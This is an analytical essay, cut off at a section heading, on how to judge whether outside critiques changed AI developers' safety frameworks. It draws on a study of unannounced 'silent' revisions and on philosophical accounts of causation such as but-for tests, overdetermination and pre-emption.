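# Did an outside critique change an AI developer's safety document? How to judge the evidence

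## Safety documents, their critics, and how to establish what changed

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents about how they will keep those models from doing severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control. The companies revise these documents often. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has issued nine versions of its main policy in under three years. Between versions, people outside the company object to parts of the text and ask for changes, and occasionally the next version contains roughly what they asked for.

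Outside criticism probably does sometimes lead a company to revise its safety document. But a company may also revise because a law requires it, because something went wrong, because its own researchers learned something, or because a competitor acted first, and any of these could have led to the same wording. Identifying the cause requires an accurate list of what changed, which the companies' own summaries of their revisions do not provide, and then evidence of why it changed.

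### The documents and their versions

The central document is the safety framework, a developer's standing statement of how it assesses and limits severe risks. The developer typically names the capabilities that would worry it, commits to testing for them, and says what it will do once a model has them. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research institute GovAI, the first RSP paired capability levels with required protections, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place in time.

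Developers publish other safety documents besides the framework. A model card or system card reports the tests on one model. A risk report gives the developer's argument about how dangerous its current models are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes this argument in numbered claims, one of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Developers also publish plans and goals, and since December 2025 Anthropic has kept a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from the RSP. These documents matter here because a developer can remove a promise from one safety document and put it in another.

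Twelve developers have published a framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, collects the versions and records how each developer explained its revisions. The explanation may be an itemised changelog, a "redline" showing every edit in the text, or a prose announcement. The table gives Zhu's dates and classification for the three developers that matter most here.

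| Framework | Version | Date | Form of the developer's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP | 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | first version |
| | 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | itemised |
| | 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | itemised |
| | 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | marked-up text |
| | 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | prose |
| | 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | marked-up text |
| | 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | marked-up text |
| | 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | marked-up text |
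| | 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | marked-up text |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Beta | December 18, 2023 | first version |
| | 2 | April 15, 2025 | itemised |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 | May 17, 2024 | first version |
| | 2.0 | February 4, 2025 | prose |
| | 3.0 | September 22, 2025 | prose |
| | 3.1 | April 17, 2026 | itemised |

The last entry in the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4. Version numbers roughly indicate the size of a revision, but they indicate its importance less reliably. On its page of current and past versions, Anthropic (2026) describes 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and 2.2 as a minor revision that amended one footnote. But that footnote defined which attackers Anthropic's security standard had to withstand, and the amendment removed sophisticated insiders from that group.

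### The critics, and what each can see

Here, an outside critique means a specific objection or recommendation about a safety document, made publicly or privately by someone the developer does not employ. Some critics can see much more than others, which affects what they could later prove.

Reviewers who work under an access agreement have the best view, and the main example is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies including Anthropic and OpenAI give it access and tokens (in effect, free use of their models). For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the August report and extensive other unpublished data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought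 it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material.

Access of this kind lets a reviewer know about a change before the public does. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the previous risk report, an original and an update, and said it expected Anthropic to change the public report as the update anticipated. But outsiders can check less of a review that relies on such access. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote of the November review, "We redacted a lot", and conceded that this made METR's work harder for others to check (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

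Organisations and academics that rate frameworks work from the published text. Zhu considers the most thorough rating so far to be a 2025 assessment by Lily Stelling and co-authors, which scored twelve developers against 65 criteria. Raters treat every company alike, which few other critics do. But each score applies only to the version rated, so it is out of date once the developer revises the text.

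Researchers who post on forums and blogs read the same public text, often with one clause in mind, and company staff sometimes answer them there. Campaigners tend to criticize the company more broadly. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a list of complaints about Anthropic by the AI-policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Calvin objects to the loosening of the RSP in version 3.0 and the weakness of the compliance framework, but also to Anthropic's conduct on chips, computing deals and lobbying. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the list at length. Such exchanges publicly record who objected to what, but a complaint about the company as a whole is hard to match to any one clause.

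Journalists see the published documents and whatever their sources pass on, but rarely the sequence of drafts. They can reveal internal disagreement that readers could not guess from the text, and a dated news story can help establish when a company learned of an objection.

The critics best placed to influence a draft often work in private and under redaction, so they can show the least about what they asked for. A blogger can prove exactly what he said and when, but usually doesn't know whether anyone editing the document read it.

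### The claim, and why the text comes first

An attribution claim states that a named critique caused a named change in a named document. An example is "The letter that this group sent in May caused the developer to add a requirement for external review in July." A reader can test this claim by looking up the letter, comparing the May and July texts, and checking what else happened in between. "Outside pressure improved the RSP" is too vague to test this way.

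Several groups rely on claims that an outside critique changed a safety document. METR is funded by donations, and anyone deciding whether to fund a reviewer or a campaign group wants to know whether its work changes anything. Critics have to choose between writing a public post, seeking private access and lobbying for a law. Legislators need to know roughly whether criticism can hold companies to voluntary policies. Developers have a stake too. McCandlish called METR's work at Anthropic a good illustration of why the company thinks outside evaluators are a good idea. Most of these people would prefer to find that criticism works, which is a reason to treat the evidence with some care.

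The first step is to check whether the commitment the critic objected to has changed. This requires comparing the specific statement in which the developer bound itself to a practice with its counterpart in the next version. Comparing the documents as a whole is not enough. A company may reword a sentence without changing the duty. It may delete a sentence from the framework but keep the duty in another document, as Anthropic did with its security-audit commitments in version 3.0. Or it may tighten one part of a commitment and loosen another in the same edit, so a critic could quote the tighter part accurately and still be wrong about the overall result.

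Establishing what changed requires comparing the texts commitment by commitment, with fixed rules about what counts as a change. Zhu's September 2026 study is the first systematic attempt to do this across the industry.

### How Zhu traced the changes

Zhu gathered 43 versions of the twelve developers' frameworks, counting re-uploaded files, along with nine companion documents and every published account of a revision. Seven developers had issued at least two labelled versions, which gives nineteen pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced twelve of these pairs in the main analysis. Most of the rest were Anthropic revisions with a marked-up text that already shows every edit.

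Zhu analysed commitments of any strength, from "must" to "may". A plain description of practice ("we test every model") counts as the strongest kind, because standing promises in policy documents are usually worded that way. This produced 710 commitment instances. For each commitment in the earlier version, Zhu looked for the passage in the later one that governs the same object, and recorded whether the developer had retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Zhu then scanned the later version for additions. If a commitment was strengthened in one respect and weakened in another, the rule was to code it as weakened and flag it.

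A change is material if it alters at least one of six things: the scope of the commitment, its threshold or trigger, who acts, how strong the obligation is, how much the developer discloses, or what consequence follows. Rewording that leaves the commitment equally strong does not count. Dropping an item from a list is material if the list begins with "including", because its items define the scope, but not if it begins with "for example", because those items only illustrate it.

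Zhu then compared each material change with the revision account, the developer's published statement of what changed. Zhu asked whether someone who read only the account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. Three cases show the possible answers.

Meta used to say that it would not release a model in its "high" risk class. Version 2 of its framework allows release with sufficient mitigations, and Meta states this change explicitly in its changelog. Zhu codes the change as announced.

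Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020–2024. In version 3.0, it dropped the figure and referred to "historical rates". The announcement said DeepMind had "sharpened" its capability levels. A reader would learn that the definitions had changed, but would be unlikely to guess that one no longer included a figure. Zhu codes this change as partially announced.

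The third case is a silent change to a promise about outside access. In the Beta version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its model releases, so that others could test them more deeply. The nearest counterpart in version 2 is a clause on third-party evaluation that leaves the matter to OpenAI's discretion. OpenAI's changelog for version 2 lists twelve items, and none of them concerns external or government access. Anyone who relied on the changelog would have no reason to ask why OpenAI loosened this promise, or who had wanted it to.

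From these codes Zhu computes a silent revision rate for each pair of versions, in a strict and a lenient form:

strict rate = (silent changes + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Only the strict rate counts partially announced changes as unannounced, so the gap between the strict and lenient rates is their share of all material changes. Zhu found 86 material changes between RSP 2.2 and 3.0. Anthropic announced 28 of them, partially announced 31 and did not announce 27. The strict rate is therefore 58 ÷ 86, or 0.67, and the lenient rate is 27 ÷ 86, or 0.31.

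### What the tracing found

For eight of the twelve pairs, the developer published some account of the revision. The other four are all from xAI, which published none. In those eight pairs, 252 of 392 material changes (64%, 95% confidence interval 59 to 69%) were silent on the strict reading, and 118 (30%) were silent on the lenient reading. For the 134 changes that were silent only on the strict reading, the developer named the kind of commitment that had changed but left the reader to find the change itself. The results for the five pairs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are below.

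| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSP 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| RSP 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Preparedness Framework Beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 0.48 | 0.11 |

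These rates depend on how finely one divides the text. Splitting one commitment into three makes the changelog's omissions look worse if it describes the three together. When Zhu counted by section instead, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. If a vague mention counts as a miss, someone who reads only the changelog misses somewhere between half and two-thirds of the changes.

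Long explanations did little to reduce the share of changes that were silent. In a post accompanying version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it would discuss "some of the thinking behind the changes", and by Zhu's count the full account of that revision ran to over 14,000 words but had only three separate items. On the strict reading, 70% of material changes were silent in prose accounts and 61% in itemised ones, a difference that Zhu could not distinguish from chance. The rate of silent changes correlated more strongly with the number of items in the account than with the number of words (rank correlations of −0.58 and −0.24), but with eight pairs neither figure is precise.

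Excluding additions, 75% of the traced material changes weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. This figure counts mixed changes as weakenings. The share is 70% when mixed changes are excluded, and between 67% and 78% when any one developer is dropped. There were also 173 additions, a third of them in Meta's 2026 revision. A framework whose old commitments were weakened may still gain something from new ones, and the study does not measure how much each change matters.

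On the strict reading, developers were also silent about 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The pattern held in seven of the eight pairs; Anthropic's first revision was the exception. This difference deserves less confidence than the 75% figure. On the lenient reading it nearly disappears (33% against 30%), so it comes from cases where a developer mentioned a class of changes without saying whether they were weakenings or strengthenings. There were only 54 strengthenings across the eight pairs, including two in OpenAI's revision and four in Anthropic's version 3.0. The significance test (p = 0.022) also treats the changes as independent, although changes within one revision are not.

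Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations. Diane Vaughan's work on the Challenger launch decision described how specialisation keeps each part of an organisation from seeing the whole. On this explanation, the people who write a changelog would record the changes they meant to make and miss the rest, whether flattering or not. John Meyer and Brian Rowan described organisations whose formal display differs from what they do. Such organisations would be especially likely to omit unflattering changes. Zhu thinks the direction result fits the second explanation but declines to infer intent, since the people who write changelogs may just be more enthusiastic about the new instruments. That caution seems right, because the result depends heavily on the strict reading, and a silent change leaves a gap in the public record but isn't by itself evidence of concealment.

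### How far to trust the numbers

The main weakness is that no human coded the texts independently of Zhu, who wrote the codebook and decided the disputed cases. A Claude model assisted with the first pass, and the reliability checks were all runs of Claude models. Anthropic, one of the companies under study, therefore made every model used in the coding. Nothing in the results suggests a bias towards Anthropic, whose version 3.0 comes out rather badly, but a check by other people or another company's models would be a stronger test.

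The findings on whether a change was material and what kind of change it was are more reliable than those on whether the developer had announced it. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. When two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments, their agreement with Zhu was 0.94 and 1.00 on whether a change was material, and 0.92 on what kind of change it was. On whether the developer had announced it, agreement was only 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff requires for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all of that disagreement was over whether a change was announced or partially announced.

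The lenient rate also fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined disputed rows and reclassified many silent changes as partially announced. The strict rate barely changed, from 67% to 64%. The finding that weakenings predominate and the rough size of the strict rate are probably safer to quote than the 30%, which is best treated as provisional. The study also has no comparison group. Nobody has measured how much change goes unmentioned when, say, a bank revises its risk policy, so it is hard to call these rates high or low for documents of this type.

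The pooled rates matter less than the data behind them when studying a single revision. Zhu released the texts and the coding sheet, with both versions of each passage, so a reader who doubts a code can check it against the wording.

### The developer's account as an incomplete list

Tracing each changelog item to its source to find out what outside critics achieved would miss more than half of the material changes, by Zhu's figures. Developers clearly announced 48% of strengthenings, 38% of additions and 30% of weakenings, so this method would also overrepresent critics' successes relative to their defeats.

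Silent changes also make it harder to find out why a document changed. When a company announces a change, it often gives a reason, which may be incomplete or self-serving but is at least something an investigator can test. Without a stated reason, the investigator has to work from dates, other documents and what people say.

Across the five revisions in the table above, the developers strengthened 33 existing commitments, added 77 new ones, and weakened, removed or relocated 156. Most critics want stricter rules, so the changes they might have prompted are mainly new commitments. An investigator who only traces the old commitments forward would miss these, and so also has to read the later version for commitments that the earlier one lacks.

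A marked-up text solves much of the problem. Anthropic has published one for five of its eight RSP revisions (Zhu writes seven, but the study lists eight pairs of versions). As a test, Zhu traced the small revision from 3.0 to 3.1. The markup showed all five material changes, while the two accompanying prose notes omitted two of them on the strict reading. Even with markup, a reader has to work out which edits matter and whether they strengthen or weaken the policy. Anthropic published no markup for version 3.0, its largest revision.

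Anthropic records changes in several places. The RSP has a changelog, and its web page has notes. The August 2026 risk report has a section on changes to the RSP since the previous report, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives old goals that the company has met or substantially modified. The compliance framework's changelog describes four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosts the document, so readers cannot check what the changelog reports about the changes. Laws in California and the European Union now require explanations of revisions, but not a list of every changed commitment.

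Some edits carry no version number. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file under the same label or at the same address with a slightly different text. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected surname or a repaired link, but two in Meta's replacement of March 2025 were material. One deleted the words "match or", which narrowed the whole framework from models that match or exceed the most advanced ones to models that exceed them. In August 2025, xAI re-uploaded its file two days after the original and removed "AISI", the usual abbreviation for a government AI safety institute, from the organisations with which it had identified topics for its biological-weapons filter. Zhu did not count this as material, since no duty changed. It still has some bearing on attribution, because anyone who downloaded the file later would not have seen the credit to an outside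 body.

For edits like these, investigators need copies of the document from before and after the change. The Internet Archive holds many. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs AI Policy Watchtower, a monitor that logs changes to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones. The log helps investigators find candidate edits and narrow down their dates. As Zhu notes, The Midas Project does not define a measure or report how reliable its entries are, so investigators still need to check each entry against both versions.

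Stelling and her co-authors had already met this difficulty when they listed the changes between versions for two developers. According to Zhu's summary, they observed that outsiders cannot tell adaptation from weakening without changelogs. For example, Google DeepMind wrote in version 2.0 that it would update a safety case (its argument that a model is acceptably safe) through adversarial testing, but in version 3.0 it wrote that it "may" do so if it deemed this necessary. The new wording weakened the duty, but it fits three possible explanations equally well: staff had found that a fixed routine wasted effort on cases where nothing had changed, they wanted fewer obligations, or someone outside had complained that the old wording was unworkable.

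## What it means to say that a critique caused a revision

People use "caused" for several different claims, so even someone who attended every drafting meeting could be unsure whether to say that a critique caused a revision. An invented example helps to separate these claims.

Suppose a company promises in its safety framework to re-test its released models "periodically". A blogger publishes a post objecting that this sets no limit on the time between tests, and asks the company to re-test at least every three months. A university lab that has not seen the post makes the same objection and request in a private letter to the company. In the next version of the framework, the company replaces "periodically" with "at least every three months", which is a material change. If the blogger says "my post caused this", they could be making any of the five claims below.

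| Claim | What it means here | What would show that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | Without the post, the company would have kept "periodically" | The company would have changed the clause anyway |
| Contributing cause | The post played a real part in the decision, even if the decision did not depend on it | Nobody who took part in the decision knew of the post or its argument |
| Timing | The change was coming, and the post brought it forward | The company published on the date it had already set |
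| Wording | The company had decided to set a limit, and took "three months" from the post | An earlier draft already had the figure |
| Agenda | The post led staff to look at the clause again, and they reached their own conclusion | Staff were already reviewing the clause |

The claims can overlap. A post that put the clause on the agenda is also a but-for cause of the revision if nobody would otherwise have looked at the clause in time for this version. But the blogger could then take more credit for the reconsideration than for its result, since staff might have reconsidered the clause and left it unchanged.

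None of the five claims is true if the company and the blogger merely agreed. Both may have read about an accident at another developer, which had left a model untested for a year, and drawn the same conclusion. In that case, the post came before the revision and matches it, but the accident led to both. The usual way to reason about such cases, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), is to imagine that the event didn't happen while keeping everything before it the same. Without the post, the accident would still have happened and the company would still have revised the clause.

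### The but-for test

The standard legal test for causation is whether the effect would have happened but for the cause. David Hume stated a version of it in 1748, and David Lewis developed it into a full theory in 1973. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, distinguishes claims about particular events, to which this test applies, from general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer". The claim that a critique caused a revision is about a particular event, so critics' success rate across many cases would not settle it.

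A company's decisions are rarely certain in advance, so the test needs to be somewhat looser. Lewis later allowed that one event depends on another if the first would have been much less likely without the second. Suppose the company had a one in ten chance of tightening the clause without the post and a six in ten chance with it. If the post appeared and the company then tightened the clause, the post was a cause, even though the company might have tightened it anyway. People outside the company are unlikely to know these chances, but the blogger does not have to prove that the revision was impossible without the post.

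A critique does not have to be enough on its own either. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, took the example of a house fire that investigators blame on a short-circuit. The short-circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. Nor was it sufficient, since the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right place. Mackie argued that the investigators mean something in between: the short-circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were enough. He called this an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. In its basic form, the result happens if and only if

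(A and X) or Y

where A is the cause in question, X is whatever else A needed, and Y covers every other way of getting the same result. In the example, A is the post. X might include a revision already on the calendar, an editor who reads the blog, and a testing team with time to spare. Y might include a new law, an incident, or a competitor's move.

According to Mackie, someone who says that A caused the result is usually claiming that A and X were present and that Y was absent. Because the claim includes Y's absence, an investigator has reason to examine rival explanations even when there is good evidence for the critique. Mackie added that one can know that A was such a condition without being able to list everything in X and Y, which helps anyone who studies a company from outside.

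He also noticed that a causal question is incomplete without a comparison. Someone who asks "What caused this man's skin cancer?" may want to know why he developed it now and not earlier, or why he developed it when other men exposed to the same radiation did not. Radiation can explain the timing, but not the difference between men who were all exposed to it. Similarly, the post may explain why the company set a limit in this version and not the last one, but if a competitor received the same complaint and did nothing, the post can't explain why the two companies acted differently.

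### Two critics with the same objection

Now suppose that staff read the post and the letter in the same week, and that either alone would have led them to change the clause. Neither is a but-for cause, because the other would have been enough, but the two together are, because the company would have kept "periodically" if staff had read neither. Applied strictly, the test implies that the critics jointly caused the change even though neither of them contributed to it.

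Philosophers call this overdetermination, and they disagree about how to describe it. Mackie compared it to a firing squad in which two bullets pass through a man's heart at once. People hesitate to say that either bullet caused the death, and Mackie thought the ordinary concept of a cause leaves us free to decide. Lewis (2000), in *Causation as Influence*, thought it unclear whether to call both candidates causes or neither, but he ruled out calling only one a cause. On either view, the blogger can't claim sole credit.

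Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, offer a definition under which each critic is a cause. They write equations for how each event depends on the others, then apply the but-for test while imagining some of the other events changed. In their example, two arsonists drop matches in a dry forest, and either match alone would burn it down. If the second match had stayed unlit, the fire would have depended on the first, so the first match is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the second. Halpern's later, stricter version allows the investigator to hold other events as they actually were, but not to change them. Since both arsonists did drop matches, only the pair counts as the cause, and each match is "part of a cause".

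The term "contributing cause" covers both descriptions. The blogger and the lab each played a part, but neither can say that their own part was necessary for the company to change the old clause.

A small change to the story reverses the but-for result. Suppose the company ignores a complaint from one outsider but acts when two unconnected outsiders make the same one. Then each critic is a but-for cause, because the clause would have stayed if either one had kept quiet. The post, the letter, the dates and both versions of the framework could be the same as before, so a reader could tell the two situations apart only by knowing how the company weighs complaints.

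Individual credit is even harder to assign when more people are involved. If a candidate wins a vote by 17 to 2, no single supporter made the difference, yet Halpern notes that the earlier definitions count all seventeen as causes. Similarly, when hundreds of people sign an open letter, it usually makes more sense to ask what effect the letter had than what effect any one signatory had.

### When the company already had a draft

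Suppose instead that the post and the letter arrived in June, when the company already had a draft saying "at least every three months". Whether they caused the revision would still depend on what would have happened to the draft without them, though the critics' opponents would probably treat the draft's existence as decisive.

If managers had already approved the limit for July and it came out then unaltered, the company and its critics merely agreed. If the company hurried it out in June to answer the post, the post affected the timing. Philosophers disagree about whether changing when an event happens is enough to count as causing it. In Jonathan Bennett's example, heavy rain in April keeps a forest from burning in May, and lightning sets it alight in June. Bennett thought it absurd to say that the rain caused the fire. Halpern and Pearl agree, but they add that the rain did cause the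 fire to happen in June rather than May. Lewis counted both hastening and delaying an event as ways of causing it. The blogger can more safely claim that the post caused the limit to take effect in June rather than July. That month might be trivial, or it might matter because the company releases a new model during it.

Managers may also have shelved the draft after staff wrote it a year ago, and the post may have given the draft's supporters a reason to bring it back. The post would then be a but-for cause of the change, even though the text is older than the post. An early draft shows that the wording did not come from the critic, but not that the company would have adopted it without the post.

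Or suppose the company had its own draft, which staff planned to finish in September, but in June they used a sentence from the lab's letter instead. Mackie discusses two criminals who commit a crime that their boss would have sent others to commit if they had refused. They still caused the crime, just as the letter caused the June revision. But the crime would have happened without them, and the framework would have had its limit by September without the letter. A funder who wants to know what the letter achieved should credit it with making the company's promise firmer three months sooner.

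### When the company reads only one critic

Now suppose there was no draft, and staff read only the post while the lab's letter sat unopened in a general inbox. If nobody was ever going to open the letter, the post is a but-for cause of the change. But if someone was due to go through the inbox before publication, and would have acted on the letter if the clause still needed fixing, the change would have happened without the post, so the post fails the but-for test. Most people would still say that the post caused the change and the letter did not.

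This is pre-emption: one potential cause acts before another can. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Halpern's definition gives the intuitive answer once the equations include the steps in between. For the two critics, they are:

post acted on = post published

letter acted on = letter sent, and post not acted on

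clause changed = post acted on, or letter acted on

Staff did not act on the letter. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the post, the clause stays the same, so the post is a cause. If we remove the letter instead, the clause still changes, whichever other facts we hold fixed. The letter is therefore not a cause, even though it was as correct as the post and may have arrived earlier.

Staff might also read both critiques and act on only one, so proof that they read a critique doesn't show that it contributed to the revision. Lewis describes soldiers who hear a sergeant and a major shout "Advance!" at the same moment. They obey the senior officer, so they advance because of the major, although they also heard the sergeant. Similarly, a company that acts on letters from research labs and disregards blogs would be changing the clause because of the letter, even if everyone on the policy team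 had read the post.

Halpern and Pearl conclude from these cases that, to show that one of two potential causes was the real one, an investigator needs a fact that would have been different if the other had been. In a shooting with two suspects, that fact may be the side on which the bullet entered. If the lab had asked for tests "every 90 days" and the blogger for tests "every three months", the phrase used in the new framework might be such a fact. How much that phrase should shift a judgement depends on how much more probable it is if the blogger was the source than if the lab was.

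Philosophers have not settled on a definition of causation that handles every case. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) remarks that the exact meanings of "preemption" and "overdetermination" are still hard to pin down, and argues that the main theories in Halpern and Pearl's tradition violate a principle they ought to satisfy. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) adopts Halpern's stricter definition but lists several later ones. One of these treats a cause as a necessary part of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the outcome, which is close to Mackie's idea. An investigator can mostly leave this dispute alone, because a better definition would not supply the information that real cases usually lack, which is who read what and what they would otherwise have done.

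### Persuasion and pressure

A company may change a clause because it now agrees with the objection, or because it wants to end the embarrassment, whether or not it agrees. The critique can be a but-for cause in either case, so the tests above don't distinguish persuasion from pressure. But the difference affects what the company is likely to write and how it is likely to act afterwards.

If the blogger persuaded the company that "periodically" is too loose, the company has a reason to fix the same fault wherever it occurs, including in clauses that nobody complained about. It might also choose a different fix from the one the blogger asked for, such as re-testing whenever someone finds a new way to get more out of a model, because that meets the concern better than a fixed interval. If the company merely felt pressure, it has a reason to fix the sentence that the blogger quoted and to stay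 close to the blogger's words, so that readers can see the match. It may also offset the stricter wording elsewhere, perhaps by adding a clause that lets an executive postpone a test.

A company that wants a complaint to stop will normally announce that it has addressed the problem. If the company strengthened its safety document without announcing the change, embarrassment is therefore a poor explanation, unless the company told the critic privately.

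The clearest differences should appear after attention has moved on. A persuaded company will probably keep testing every three months, even when a test delays a launch, and give the testing team enough staff to do so. A company that only wanted to end the embarrassment is more likely to let tests run late or loosen the clause in a later version.

We can also imagine varying the argument and the publicity separately. If persuasion caused the change, the same good argument would have succeeded with few readers, and a weak argument would have failed even with the same large audience. If pressure caused it, the opposite is true. A change that follows the lab's private letter is better evidence of persuasion than one that follows a widely read post. But private critics also have some power to embarrass the developer, since the lab could publish its letter.

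These predictions are only tendencies. A persuaded company may make a narrow edit because it is short of time, and a company under pressure may make a sweeping one to be safe. The two motives also mix, since people within a company want different things. The policy team may have agreed with the objection for months, while the executives agreed to act only after a bad headline. If the change needed both, the argument and the publicity were each but-for causes. A company that begins quarterly testing under pressure may also come to believe in the tests after finding them useful.

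### Partial adoption and changes in the wrong direction

Companies often give critics part of what they asked for. Suppose the new clause says "at least every six months". As in the June fire, we can follow Halpern and Pearl and state each cause together with its alternative. The post may have caused the company to choose six months rather than no limit. Something else, such as the testing team's workload, may have caused it to choose six months rather than three. If so, the blogger can claim credit for the existence of a limit, but not for its length.

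A critique can also cause a change that the critic would hate. The company's lawyers might read the post, agree that "periodically" is too vague to defend, and delete the promise. The post would then be a but-for cause of a weakening, even though criticism of a loose rule tends to push companies towards stricter ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Lewis's warning against confusing what a kind of event generally leads to with what an event of that kind caused in a particular case. A critic who claims credit for the changes they wanted should also accept responsibility for changes like this one.

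A critic who caused a clause's wording is not necessarily responsible for all of the clause's effects. In an example by Douglas Ehring, a man throws potassium salts into a fire, the flame turns purple, and the purple flame ignites something nearby. The salts caused the colour, but it seems wrong to say they caused the ignition. Similarly, suppose the company had already decided to set a three-month limit, and the blogger only caused the company to write "three months" instead of "90 days". If the limit later delays a dangerous model, the blogger did not cause the delay.

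### A weakening that never appeared

Some successful critiques leave the text unchanged. Suppose the framework already says "at least every three months", and staff draft a version that goes back to "periodically". The lab sees the draft in confidence and objects, and the company drops the edit. The published wording stays the same, so Zhu's method would record the commitment as retained, even though the company would have weakened it without the lab's objection.

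Here the lab prevented something that would have ended the commitment, which philosophers call double prevention. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that even sophisticated counterfactual accounts cannot handle all the known cases of double prevention, overdetermination and pre-emption together. The lab's case is simple because it passes the ordinary but-for test, but it is hard to prove because the evidence consists of a draft that belongs to the company and an objection that the lab may have agreed to keep secret.

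A critic can also easily claim to have prevented a change when there was none to prevent. Halpern discusses a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a man's coffee. An assassin had meant to poison the coffee but changed his mind, and the man survives. Most people would say that the antidote did not save him, since there was no poison. Likewise, a campaigner who warns against weakening a clause, and then sees it survive, has prevented nothing if nobody at the company planned to weaken it. A claim of prevention therefore first needs evidence that someone had such a plan.

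In another version of the story, the assassin adds the poison only because he knows that the bodyguard has added the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. If the bodyguard had stayed at home, there would have been no poison either. A company could similarly circulate a weak draft that it expects to withdraw, so that it appears to have listened. Halpern admits that his definition still counts the antidote as a cause of survival, given that the poison is in the cup, although this is counterintuitive. An investigator should therefore ask why the company proposed the weakening as well as why it dropped it.

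Fear of criticism may also stop staff from drafting changes that would weaken the document. This could be an important effect of having critics, but it does not support the claim that a critique caused a revision, because no particular critique was involved.

### Whether "influence" would do instead

One might object that "cause" is too demanding a word, and that it would be more honest to say the blogger influenced the framework. Frameworks have many authors, nobody can observe what the company would have done without the post, and a strict standard would leave many real contributions without credit.

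The objection is reasonable against a rule that counts only but-for causes. But the weaker standard of a contributing cause already covers the two critics whose objections were each enough on their own. Someone who says instead that the post "influenced" the framework is still claiming that it played some part, and still needs evidence that rules out mere agreement.

"Influence" is also too broad, although Lewis's attempt to define causation in terms of it does set one demanding condition. A range of changes to the cause would have to have changed whether, when or how the effect happened. In the blogger's case, it is therefore useful to ask whether the framework would say six months if the post had asked for six months, and whether the change would have come later if the post had appeared in August.

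But small effects can pass the same test. If poison works more slowly on a full stomach, then a victim's dinner influences the time and manner of his death, though few people would call the dinner a cause of death. A reader who reports a misspelling likewise influences the text of a framework. Lewis replied that such differences are usually small enough to neglect and that causation is partly a matter of degree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics still find the theory too permissive. Jovanovic (2025), in *Frankfurt-Style Counterexamples to Influence Theory of Causation*, challenges it on other grounds and points out that Lewis restricted it to deterministic worlds. That restriction makes the theory hard to apply to a committee that could have decided either way.

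"Influenced" can mean anything from a corrected spelling to a new safety requirement, so the word alone does little to help a funder decide whether to support the critic. It is reasonable to use when there is evidence that staff used a critique but no evidence of what they would have done without it. Even then, the claim should specify whether the critique influenced the decision to change the clause, the date of the change, or only the wording.

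## How much a piece of evidence should change a judgement

Anyone who studies a company's safety framework from outside is trying to explain a decision that a few people made in private. Political scientists often face the same problem, and many use process tracing, which tests a causal claim about one case by looking for the traces that each rival explanation would leave. If a blogger's post led a company to tighten a clause, the new text may contain a phrase from the post. If a new law led to the change, the company probably revised the clause shortly before the law took effect, and other companies under the same law probably made similar edits.

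A trace can fit the claim and still be poor evidence for it, because it may fit rival explanations just as well. The investigator therefore has to judge how strongly each trace supports one explanation over the others.

### Four tests

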